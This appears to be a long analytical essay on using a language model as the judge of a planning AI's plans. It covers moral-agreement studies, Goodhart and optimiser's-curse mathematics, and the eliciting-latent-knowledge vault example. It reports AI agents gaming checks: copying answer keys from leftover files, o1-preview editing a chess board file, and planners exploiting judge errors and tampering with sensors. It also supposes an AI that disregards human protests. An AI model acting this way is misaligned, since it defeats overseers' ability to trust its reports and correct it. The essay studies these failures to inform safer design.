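A model that agreed perfectly with people's moral judgements would also repeat their mistakes. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to maths questions, including errors such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raised a similar objection to the first version of Delphi, which gave verdicts even though a large sample of judgements can at best describe what people think. In the published version of the Delphi paper, Jiang's team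 state that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in their data.

### Comparisons with ethicists

Comparing models with ethicists might come closer to measuring reflective judgement, because ethicists' work is to think about hard cases. Several studies have used The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In one, by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues, 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to *Scientific American*.

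The evaluators were not ethicists, and GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and showed the model one of Appiah's replies so it would match his style. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. None of the raters knew which advice came from the model.

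Raters found the two sources about equally useful. When they saw the advice side by side, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

Both studies measured how good people said the advice seemed to them, and good writing can make advice seem better. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explains why GPT-4's moral reasoning outscored undergraduates' in an earlier study. Matching Appiah's style reduces the effect of style, but a fluent argument can still persuade a reader of a bad conclusion.

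There is also no single expert opinion for a model to match. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only approximate the judgments of the one who had trained it.

### Answers that change with the wording

Some answers measure none of the four things, because they depend on the question's wording. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.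 For example, a model might advise against both leaving an important call to help a roommate and staying on the call.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that rewording a question this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

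The team traced both biases to later training. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that a version of Llama 3.1 trained only on text lacked them, while the version tuned as a chatbot had both. Maier concluded that people's ratings of a model's answers aren't enough to catch such biases. A rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

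*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) repeated the test on ten newer models, with 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang separated several biases that a yes-or-no question mixes together, including a bias towards the word "no", a bias towards whichever option comes first or last, and a preference for affirming whatever the question asks. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of 0.91 against "yes", most of which came from the word itself.

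GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, seemed almost unbiased when Huang reversed the question. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model favoured the affirmative option by 0.42. A developer who checked only the reversed question would have missed this bias.

The models' underlying views were steadier than their verdicts. When Huang asked for numerical ratings, the spread across equivalent versions of the question was only 0.10 to 0.21. The models also decided consistently when they answered in their own words and a second model recorded their decisions. Developers can therefore get much more reliable answers by asking for ratings and averaging over several wordings. The wording mattered most where a model was nearly undecided, so the gain should be largest on contested questions.

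In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' morals no longer held.

Switching to a new model can also change the verdicts. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models 1,000 times each on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini, a reasoning model, 99.2%. On whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, the figures were 0% and 40.1%, so the two models' answers can't both be accurate reports of what people think.

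### Whose judgements the models repeat

Delphi correctly predicted that people would find a greeting kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared several models' answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 gave the answers closest to those of people in such countries.

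The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers similar tests based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world which lives a self-driving car should spare. Larger models' answers largely follow average human preferences but exaggerate them until they are almost all-or-nothing. A planner that relies on these answers can therefore treat a question as settled when people divide 60 to 40 on it. How well the answers match people's also varies with the language of the prompt.

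A second model is only a partial check on a model's moral answers, because models tend to share quirks. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten leading models judge single acts and then people described by two acts. Some pairs scored higher or lower than the separate acts would predict, and these were often the same pairs across models, with an average correlation of 0.565.

### Two meanings of "human values"

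How much these measurements matter depends on what "human values" means. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post thought the two sides used the phrase differently. In this participant's view, Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or how they would judge a situation, while MIRI's researchers meant roughly what people would conclude after longer, better-informed reflection. Yudkowsky, who proposed this idea, calls it coherent extrapolated volition.

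Yudkowsky wanted the idealised version because people have never imagined most of the borderline cases a powerful AI could bring about. No set of labelled examples would cover these cases, and people would have to argue them through to find out what they thought.

The participant considered this far beyond GPT-4, because it would require new moral ideas and might be about as hard as original scientific work. A later model might manage it, but people would still need a way to tell a sound extrapolation from a persuasive one. The participant also doubted that the idealised version was coherent. For example, people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order.

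Extrapolation also involves deciding which of people's judgements are mistakes, which can't be done from behaviour alone. A chess champion who makes a weak move in a prize match has blundered, but may make the same move against a young daughter deliberately, out of kindness. Language models handle examples like this sensibly because people write so much about one another's motives. It is less clear that they could identify a mistake most writers share.

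Barnett agreed that solving the whole problem would take something like extrapolated volition. He argued that ordinary judgement could be enough for an AI with a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing patients or causing other harm. In its explanations, MIRI had recommended building such an AI before an autonomous superintelligence, and had treated even describing a safe task as a hard problem.

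The philosopher John Rawls took a position between the two, which Jiang's team use as Delphi's theoretical basis. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's moral judgements. He later added that general principles should sometimes overrule those judgements, because a method based on judgements alone would preserve shared prejudices. Delphi mainly implements the 1951 proposal.

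If human values are what people say they value, the studies of agreement measure the right thing. By that standard, current models are close to adequate on everyday questions, and developers can test for and partly correct problems with wording and culture. But a judge built to this standard would approve of the chicken sheds, because 65% of the residents do.

On the idealised reading, a model that matched the residents perfectly would be wrong about the sheds. If it condemned the sheds, it might have predicted what the residents would think after a month of argument, or it might be repeating the views of the people who trained it. Agreement scores would count the condemnation as an error in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

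### Ordinary cases and cases chosen by an optimiser

Whichever meaning is right, high agreement on ordinary cases is an achievement. Delphi accepts killing a bear to save a child but condemns killing one to please a child, a distinction that would be hard to program by hand. A model with this ability can be a useful labeller as long as the outputs it judges resemble the test cases.

An accuracy figure is an average over the cases that testers chose. They mostly choose short, plausible situations, without regard to how the model will score them, so the figure reflects only how often the model errs in situations like these. A planner selects outcomes that the model scores highly, so it tends to select ones the model overrates.

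Larger tests help only slowly. If a judge makes no mistakes on 500 randomly chosen cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6%. At an error rate just under that limit, the judge would still misjudge nearly 600 plans in a search over 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the plans resemble the test cases, and a planner searching for unusually high scores may favour plans that don't.

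Visitors to Delphi's public website carried out a weak search of this kind by typing in questions. They found errors that its 92.8% accuracy gave little reason to expect, including on queries about mass genocide "for greater good", a subject the training data hardly covered. Jiang's team collected human judgements on some of the failed queries and used them to train an improved model. Disagreements on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

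## Why a strong planner would exploit the judge

Delphi's visitors found errors by typing in whatever occurred to them. A planner searching for highly rated plans would find errors faster, and it would also act on them. The main argument against using a language model as a value function has five premises:

1. For some plans, the judge's score J differs from the true value V.
2. Some of the plans open to the planner have a low V but a J at least as high as any good plan's.
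3. The planner searches for plans with a high J.
4. Its search is strong enough to find the overrated ones.
5. Nothing else in the system stops it from carrying them out.

If all five hold, the planner will probably carry out a bad plan that the judge rates highly, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Yudkowsky calls this effect Goodhart's Curse, and an article of that name compares such a planner to a genie that seems to hunt for loopholes in a wish. The genie appears to do this because it looks for very high scores, which are unusually likely to be errors, and not because it is malicious.

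The premises don't specify who or what produces J, so the argument has the same structure whether a person or a language model rates the plans. If a person rates them, the errors are those of someone who is hurried, flattered or misinformed. If a language model rates them, J is a different function with different errors, perhaps far fewer. Barnett's claim that GPT-4 judges about as well as an ordinary person therefore doesn't answer the argument, which applies to an ordinary person's ratings too. A better judge helps only if it makes one of the premises false, for example by making so few errors that the planner can't find them.

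### A judge that is wrong once in 10,000 times

The rarer good plans are, the more accurate the judge needs to be. Suppose one plan in a million is good, and the judge accepts every good plan and one in 10,000 bad plans. It is then right about 99.99% of plans drawn at random. But out of a million plans, it accepts the one good plan and about 100 bad ones, so only about 1% of the plans it accepts are good.

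If g is the share of plans that are good and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of accepted plans that are good = g / (g + f(1 − g))

With a false-positive rate of one in a million, about half the plans the judge accepts are good. To raise that share to 99%, the developers would need a rate of about one in 100 million.

Searching for longer doesn't help. A planner that stops at the first accepted plan will look at about 9,900 plans on average, and the accepted plan will be bad 99 times out of 100. If the planner keeps searching, it will find more accepted plans, but the same proportion of them will be bad.

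*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same limit in programming. The researchers had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in one benchmark, then ran the solutions that passed the benchmark's standard tests through a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong solutions among those that passed. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalised each wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and passing solutions to hard tasks are more often wrong. The checkers in this study were tests written by people, but the researchers also list language-model judges as imperfect checkers.

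Real judges can be far less accurate than the one in the example. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a model that watched clips of a robot handling a can and accepted 26.1% of the failures. Tuning its instructions on three demonstrations cut this to 0% on those clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the successes. A planner can often tolerate those missed successes, because it can look for another good plan when the judge rejects one. But a few clips without an error can't establish an error rate of one in a million, which by the rule of three would take about three million error-free clips.

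A bad plan that passes because of a systematic bias in the judge will probably pass again if developers ask the judge a second time. If the errors were random noise, a bad plan would pass both times only once in 100 million.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it draws plans at random, whereas a competent planner proposes good plans much more often. If one in 100 of its proposals is good, 99% of the plans accepted by the original judge, with its false-positive rate of one in 10,000, will be good. But if the planner has learned which features raise the score, more of its bad proposals will have those features, and the judge's false-positive rate will rise.

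### The optimiser's curse

Most judges return a score rather than just a yes or no, so a planner can pick the plan with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this kind of choice in business, where analysts estimate the value of several options and an executive takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will usually turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

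*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for the case where every option is really worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is overestimated by about 0.85 on average when there are three options, and by about 2 when there are 30.

The executive in that case is disappointed but loses nothing, because the options were equally good. Now suppose that the plans differ in value and that J = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. If V and X each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 plans scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55.

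On average, half of that score is error, because V and X vary equally and so contribute equally to any given total. Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results* makes the same point about trials of charitable projects. In its example, a project with a measured result of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 is expected to be noise.

| Plans compared | Expected top score | Expected true value of that plan | Expected true value of the best plan available |
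|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the planner searches more plans, the judge overrates the winner by more, but the winner also gets better. A planner with this judge always achieves about 71% of what it could with a perfect one. The optimiser's curse alone therefore doesn't lead to disaster when the judge's errors are independent, bell-shaped and equally large for every plan. For disaster, the errors have to be worse than that in some way.

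A judge's errors might be much larger for some plans than for others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others would lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about 90% of the time. A language-model judge's errors are likely to be least predictable for the plans that least resemble its training data.

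Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy based on Bayes' rule. Before choosing, the agent combines each estimate with its prior expectation of what such options are worth, giving noisier estimates less weight. This would halve every score in the table and leave the ranking unchanged. In the dollar example, it would usually change the choice, because the agent would give the five uncertain estimates little weight.

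To apply the remedy, a planner has to know where its judge is unreliable. *Goodhart's Curse* objects that the prior and the estimates of reliability can contain mistakes too, and that a wide search will find plans that benefit from those mistakes. The remedy works well for an executive with ten options and a record of past forecasts, but it is much less dependable for a planner considering new kinds of plans that have no such record.

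### When more selection stops helping

The shape of the error distribution also matters, especially how often extreme errors occur. Under a bell curve, extreme values quickly become rare. Fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A very high total of V and X therefore most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X, because a single enormous value would be much rarer.

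A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so it produces extreme values more often. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that if the true value V and the error X are both heavy-tailed, a very high total usually comes from one enormous value and one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous value is almost always the error.

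Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a theorem about this case. It has four conditions:

- The true value V and the error X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, a very large sum of two errors is nearly always due to just one of them.
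- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected value of V among plans scoring at least t approaches the plain average of V as t rises:

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

Mild selection can still help, but as the planner demands higher scores, the expected value of its plan falls back to that of a plan picked at random. The result is different when the errors are independent and have very light tails, such as bell-shaped ones. Kwa and colleagues also proved that in this case, if V has no upper limit, the expected value of the chosen plan grows without limit as the required score rises.

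It is doubtful whether the first theorem applies to real judges. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 passages written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly bell-shaped, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A judge that rates plans from 0 to 10 also can't give the ever-higher scores the theorem depends on. But capping the scale doesn't make the judge safe, because many plans may tie at 10. Safety then depends on how many of those plans are good, as in the example of the judge that accepts or rejects.

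Independence is the least realistic condition. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out that a careful expert normally forms a sound view of a proposal, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The error then depends on what the plan says and does.

Dependence between the judge's errors and a plan's true quality can ruin the outcome even without heavy tails or manipulation. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the judge rates the best and worst plans perfectly but makes large, bell-shaped errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling plans that the judge happens to overrate. A judge equally noisy about every plan would also overrate some excellent ones.

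The theorem is also weaker than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Another commenter objected that a plan no better than average leaves the planner where it started, which is hardly a catastrophe. The post's reply was that for a very capable AI, an average plan might mean putting the world into a random state, which would be catastrophic. The reply agreed that independent errors can't make the selected plan worse than average. It described the case where selection actively makes things worse as more important, but said no simple way to model it had been found.

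### The child who aims at his mother's evaluations

The AI researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker described that more important case in 2022, in a parable about a boy who misbehaves at school. His mother wants him to work hard and behave well, and she can change what he cares about. She can make him care either about doing those things or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well.

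At first the two versions of the boy act alike. Then the one who cares about his mother's evaluations learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans that involve the teacher a little higher. He starts to work less hard and spend more time near the gym.

As he becomes cleverer, he studies how she judges and finds that people judge badly. Perhaps, if he writes strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, his model of her returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The other boy could understand her weaknesses just as well, but he has no reason to exploit them, because he values hard work and writing symbols on a blackboard isn't hard work.

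The first boy is *aiming at the score*, meaning that the evaluation itself motivates him. Turner and Baker were criticising AIs designed to choose their actions by searching for the highest evaluation, such as the planner that Barnett's function would guide. They did not object to using a judge in training, which might produce either boy. Nor were they describing tampering with the judge, since the boy does nothing to his mother and only consults his own model of her.

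Turner and Baker argued that a better description of human values would not fix such a design, because it fails for simple goals too. If the goal is to make diamonds, the judge might count the diamonds predicted to exist in 100 years. A plan could then score well by producing a glut of diamonds for that one day, or by exploiting a mistake in the prediction. If the judge were instead a group of people who spent 5,000 years thinking about each plan, some possible plan would impair their minds and make them report a huge number. Turner and Baker expected the same problem with petting dogs, planting flowers and even playing noughts and crosses.

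If they are right, it matters less whether GPT-4 has captured the complexity of human values, since even a planner that only had to make diamonds would exploit its judge. But noughts and crosses is a poor example, because a short program can check a finished board without error. Stroebl and colleagues similarly note that a proof checker never accepts a false proof. An exact judge is possible when the thing it judges is a string of symbols. Diamonds and dogs are physical, so a judge has to infer their condition from measurements, descriptions or predictions. A plan can affect those without producing the result people wanted.

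### People and models as targets

The parable would work the same way if the mother were a language model. But in practice, a model differs from a person as a target, and many of the differences help both the planner and the developers.

A planner can query a language model almost without limit. A person who takes five minutes to read a plan would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read 10,000, so a planner with a human judge might submit only 100. With a language model as the judge, it could submit all 10,000. In the table above, going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the expected error in the winning score from 1.77 to 2.72, although the winning plan is also better.

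Developers can keep a judge model unchanged, which lets a planner revise a plan one sentence at a time and keep whatever raises the score. A human reviewer might become suspicious on seeing the hundredth version of the same proposal. A planner that can read the judge's weights can also calculate which words to change. Kwa and colleagues ran this kind of attack on a reward model for 1,000 rounds. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chatbot's ordinary outputs. The gain was modest, and a chatbot would almost never write such text by chance, but Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a stronger search would find worse errors.

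Every copy of a model has the same errors, so if thousands of planners use the same judge, a trick that works once will work for all of them. People's weaknesses vary more, so a second person may see through a plan that fooled the first, but a second copy of the same model adds little protection.

Developers benefit from the same properties. They can query the judge millions of times before a planner does, reproduce any failure exactly, and retrain the model on it. The judge does not tire after thousands of plans, and nobody can bribe or threaten it. A commenter on Barnett's post noted that designers can also write the model into the AI exactly. To use a human judge, designers have to refer to someone in the outside world, and the AI might interfere with that person or their answers. A planner might still tamper with the computer that runs the model.

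Retraining has to remove a very large share of the errors to make much difference. In the example with one good plan in a million, raising the share of good plans among those the judge approves from 1% to 50% requires eliminating about 99 of every 100 false positives. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies this kind of retraining to a world model, a network that predicts the results of an agent's actions. The method collects the action sequences the planner chooses, corrects the resulting trajectories, and trains the world model on them. Each round addresses errors the planner is currently finding, but a stronger planner, or the same planner searching elsewhere, may find others.

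A human judge's slowness protects people only while the planner can't predict the judge. The boy in the parable consults his own model of his mother, which takes none of her time. Similarly, a planner with a good model of its human reviewers could compare a million plans privately and show them only the winner. This would give it unlimited queries against a human judge, as it would have against a language model, and its developers could not retrain the human.

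### Whether the judge's errors reach the top

Few would dispute that a realistic judge makes some errors. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy can raise the expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. The paper proves that if an agent may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless one is constant or they rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum over the situations it visits and the actions it takes there. When two such sums use different weights, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one and lower the other.

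*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to an agent's predictions. Even if the judge is perfect, a planner with a slightly wrong world model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, provided the set of policies is large enough. Skalse and colleagues had shown that safe, non-trivial proxies exist when an agent has a finite list of policies, but the later paper found no equivalent guarantee for world models. It found that if people can tolerate small losses, a planner is safe as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead.

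These theorems don't by themselves show that a strong planner would exploit the judge. They count a judge as hackable if it misranks two mediocre plans, even if the plan it rates highest is excellent. The exploitation argument requires errors at the top of the ranking, and *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for such errors.

A plan has more ways to look good if it doesn't also have to be good, which is an informal reason to expect errors among the highest-scoring plans. A forum essay describes two superintelligences competing for an inspector's approval. One looks after happy people who do as they like. The other controls puppets that can display any feeling on command. The puppets will probably score higher on any test of apparent happiness, because happy people don't spend all their time showing that they are happy. The planner picks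 the world with the highest score, so it may pick a fake even if truly happy worlds are more common because faking happiness takes extra work. Their greater number would help if the planner chose at random among the worlds that pass inspection.

Experiments suggest that whether a strong planner would exploit the judge depends on the judge and the task. In best-of-N, a common method, a model writes N answers and the one that a reward model scores highest is kept. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports that with a large enough N, the score can keep rising while the share of correct answers falls, even without retraining the model. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as selection gets stronger, true value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The exploitation argument is about judges for which true value eventually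 falls, and developers can't identify these judges from their average accuracy.

### Planners that compare only a few plans

A common reply, which Turner and Baker made themselves, is that no real agent searches every possible plan. Someone choosing between three research projects may pass over the most promising one because of a bad mood. They may also overrate a project, but such errors are usually small and won't be fatal. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is only 0.85 standard deviations.

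A critic answered that it matters where the three plans came from, since an agent capable enough to be useful doesn't draw them at random. Suppose each is the best of 10,000 rough ideas that the agent scored with a quick imitation of the judge. The agent then compares only three plans, but it has chosen them from 30,000 ideas.

Ordinary software can work like this. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 writes programs in batches of eight. Each program's score combines its visible test results with a rating from Claude Opus 4.8, and the two highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next batch. After 12 rounds the search has compared only 96 programs, but the last eight build on the winners of 11 earlier rounds.

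The critic's answer is partly right, but the few plans may already have been selected for exploiting the judge's errors. An agent that learned to plan by imitating competent people would propose things competent people do, and the judge's weaknesses would have little influence on its ideas. That influence could be large if developers trained the agent on the judge's scores. Comparing few plans is therefore safe only if the process that produced them was not itself optimising for high scores.

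### Whether the planner can find the errors

If overrated plans are rare enough, even a wide search will probably miss them. Suppose a planner faces 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million possible plans. If one plan in a trillion fools the judge, and the planner's options are no more likely to do so than other plans, the chance that any of them will is only about 1 in 30,000.

Many planners improve a plan step by step, moving each time towards a higher score. This can lead them directly to an error, without relying on chance. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined planners that search through the predictions of published world models. Some searches ended in adversarial plans, which succeed in the model's predictions but fail in reality, and the world models could not recognise them. Limiting the actions to a normal range removed only some of these plans.

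In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control model proposed several actions and a checker predicted how safe and useful each would be. The more actions the checker compared, the more the selection favoured those with over-optimistic predictions. These planners are simpler than the AI that worries Turner and Baker, and they found their judges' errors without reasoning about how the judges worked.

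There is less evidence for language-model judges. *When the World Is the Test Suite* calls it plausible that a search over programs would favour those that exploit a judge's recurring blind spot, but says nobody has measured this systematically.

### What else might stop a bad plan

A filter that rejects suspicious plans may stop a planner from acting on a plan that the judge overrates. If the planner keeps searching until a plan passes both the judge and the filter, however, the two together act as a new judge. The planner can still exploit the original judge's errors, but only those that the filter misses.

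A check that the planner can't search against is more useful. Suppose the judge has accepted 100 bad plans and one good one, and a separate reviewer sees them only after the search has ended. If the reviewer accepts 1% of bad plans and all good ones, about one bad plan will remain alongside the good one. This works only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the judge and developers don't send the planner back to try again after each rejection. Repeated retries would gradually make the reviewer part of what the planner searches against.

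Designers could also have the AI treat the judge's score as evidence about what people value, rather than maximise it. The AI would then be cautious wherever the evidence was weak, and would learn from objections. *Goodhart's Curse* argues that somebody still has to define the values that the evidence is about. Suppose the designers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it takes people's protests seriously, because they are evidence about that property. Later it scans a brain in detail, and the property turns out to be whatever brains most crave. The AI concludes that it should give everyone heroin. It ignores people who shout at it to stop, because it can no longer learn anything about the property from their protests.

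The example depends on a bad definition, and a better one might not fail this way. But the AI's caution, which protected people, came from its ignorance and disappeared as it learned more, while the mistake in the definition remained. Developers who tested the AI earlier would have seen it heed every objection.

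## Judging an outcome from a description of it

A language model judges an outcome from a text, an image or a log, and never sees the outcome itself. The agent under review has often written that material or influenced its contents. In the bridge example, the judge scored a summary of an inspection report, which was itself only an engineer's account of the bridge.

Suppose the city then has an AI agent manage the repair. The agent files a report with photographs and strain-gauge readings, and a judge scores the repair from the file. If the agent truthfully reports that the contractors painted over the crack, and the judge still rates the repair as sound, that is *misjudgement*, an error about a true description. If the agent leaves out a second crack, or reports that the contractors replaced the bearing when they didn't, that is *misreporting*. If somebody has moved the strain gauge to an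 undamaged beam, so that it gives healthy readings whatever happens to the bearing, that is *tampering*, which alters the evidence or the test.

A judge that knows more about bridges will catch the paint, but it won't catch the missing crack unless something else in the file hints at it. If D(o) is the description of outcome o that reaches the judge, and S is the score the judge gives to a description, then

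J(o) = S(D(o))

A language model that judges outcomes only from their descriptions gives the same score to two outcomes with the same description. If a sound bridge is worth 10, a cracked one is worth 0 and their files are identical, any score will be wrong by at least 5 for one of them. Improving the model's values can't reduce that error, but giving it more information about the bridges can.

### The three errors in working systems

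All three errors have occurred in practice. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrote prompts and another judged the results, mostly for reviewing contracts and rating software.

Some of the software ratings were plain misjudgements and cannot be explained by an incomplete description, because the judge was given the code itself. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it, so it would crash under sustained use. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error. The judge identified this but described it favourably as defensive programming.

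Misreporting can be harder to recognise. In early runs on 47 contract cases, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, and they copied the expected answers. They passed 100% of the cases, compared with 68.1% for the same system without access to the files. The judge compared the answers with the key correctly but had no information about where the answers had come from, so it credited the agents with analysis they had not done. The copying came to light because the agents passed a case that no honest analysis would have passed. Its faulty key treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation.

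The rewritten prompt that filled explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary led to misreporting too, because it changed only what the judge read.

An optimiser can tamper with a judge without intending to deceive. In one of Wahi's prototypes, an optimiser was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings closer to those of experts. It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge began returning text that the software couldn't read. The software then rated everything 3 instead. This happened to reduce the average error against the experts' ratings from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken instructions as the best version.

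An exact judge can fail in this way too. TIME reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview, while losing to a strong chess program, edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. The rules of chess determine who is winning from a given position, but the file no longer showed the position the two sides had reached.

Wahi's examples come from one family of models and mostly from single runs. In a later paper, Wahi describes the vocabulary case as evidence of exploitation, not as a controlled estimate of how it develops. The cases show that these errors happen in ordinary systems, but not how common they are.

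### The diamond in the vault

The best-known thought experiment about this problem is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault has a camera and many mechanical devices, which the AI can combine in ways too complicated for people to follow.

The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

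1. A predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record.
2. A judge says whether the predicted video looks good. In the original example, a model learns to imitate people's verdicts.
3. A search tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best verdict.

People don't have to understand the actions, since they can check the video to see whether the diamond is still there. But the search may find a sequence of actions that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that interferes with the camera so that it shows the diamond on its pedestal after a thief has taken it. The predictor can be perfectly accurate in both cases, because it predicts only what the camera will show.

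A judge with perfect values, which knows exactly how much the diamond in the vault matters compared with everything else, could still be misled by misreporting and tampering. It would not praise a program for discarding errors, because that mistake came from valuing the wrong thing. But it would still approve the fake, since the video doesn't show whether the diamond is real, and it would still approve the footage from the altered camera. It could misjudge even a true and complete list of actions, because it might read the step that disables the camera without understanding what that step does.

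Barnett's proposal assumes that the description given to the language model includes the relevant facts. The ideal function in the Arbital passage he cited works from a physical description of the universe, which would show the fake diamond and the altered camera. A language model gets a few paragraphs or pictures, and its everyday moral sense can't supply facts they omit.

Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but doubt these would be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also think it would be dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

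Developers would prefer to extract the predictor's information about what happened. To predict the altered camera's footage correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Developers could train an additional part of the network, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases people can't follow.

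Two reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. They agree on every simple case, but when a plan would fool a person, the human simulator repeats the person's mistake. If the training answers contain any human errors, the simulator scores better because it copies them. Wentworth's plan to train a network on people's ratings had the same problem.

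The questions in this thought experiment are factual, so answering them doesn't require a theory of ethics. Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that answers to such questions would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions about what they want until later. On this view, making sure a judge knows the facts is more urgent than making sure it has good values.

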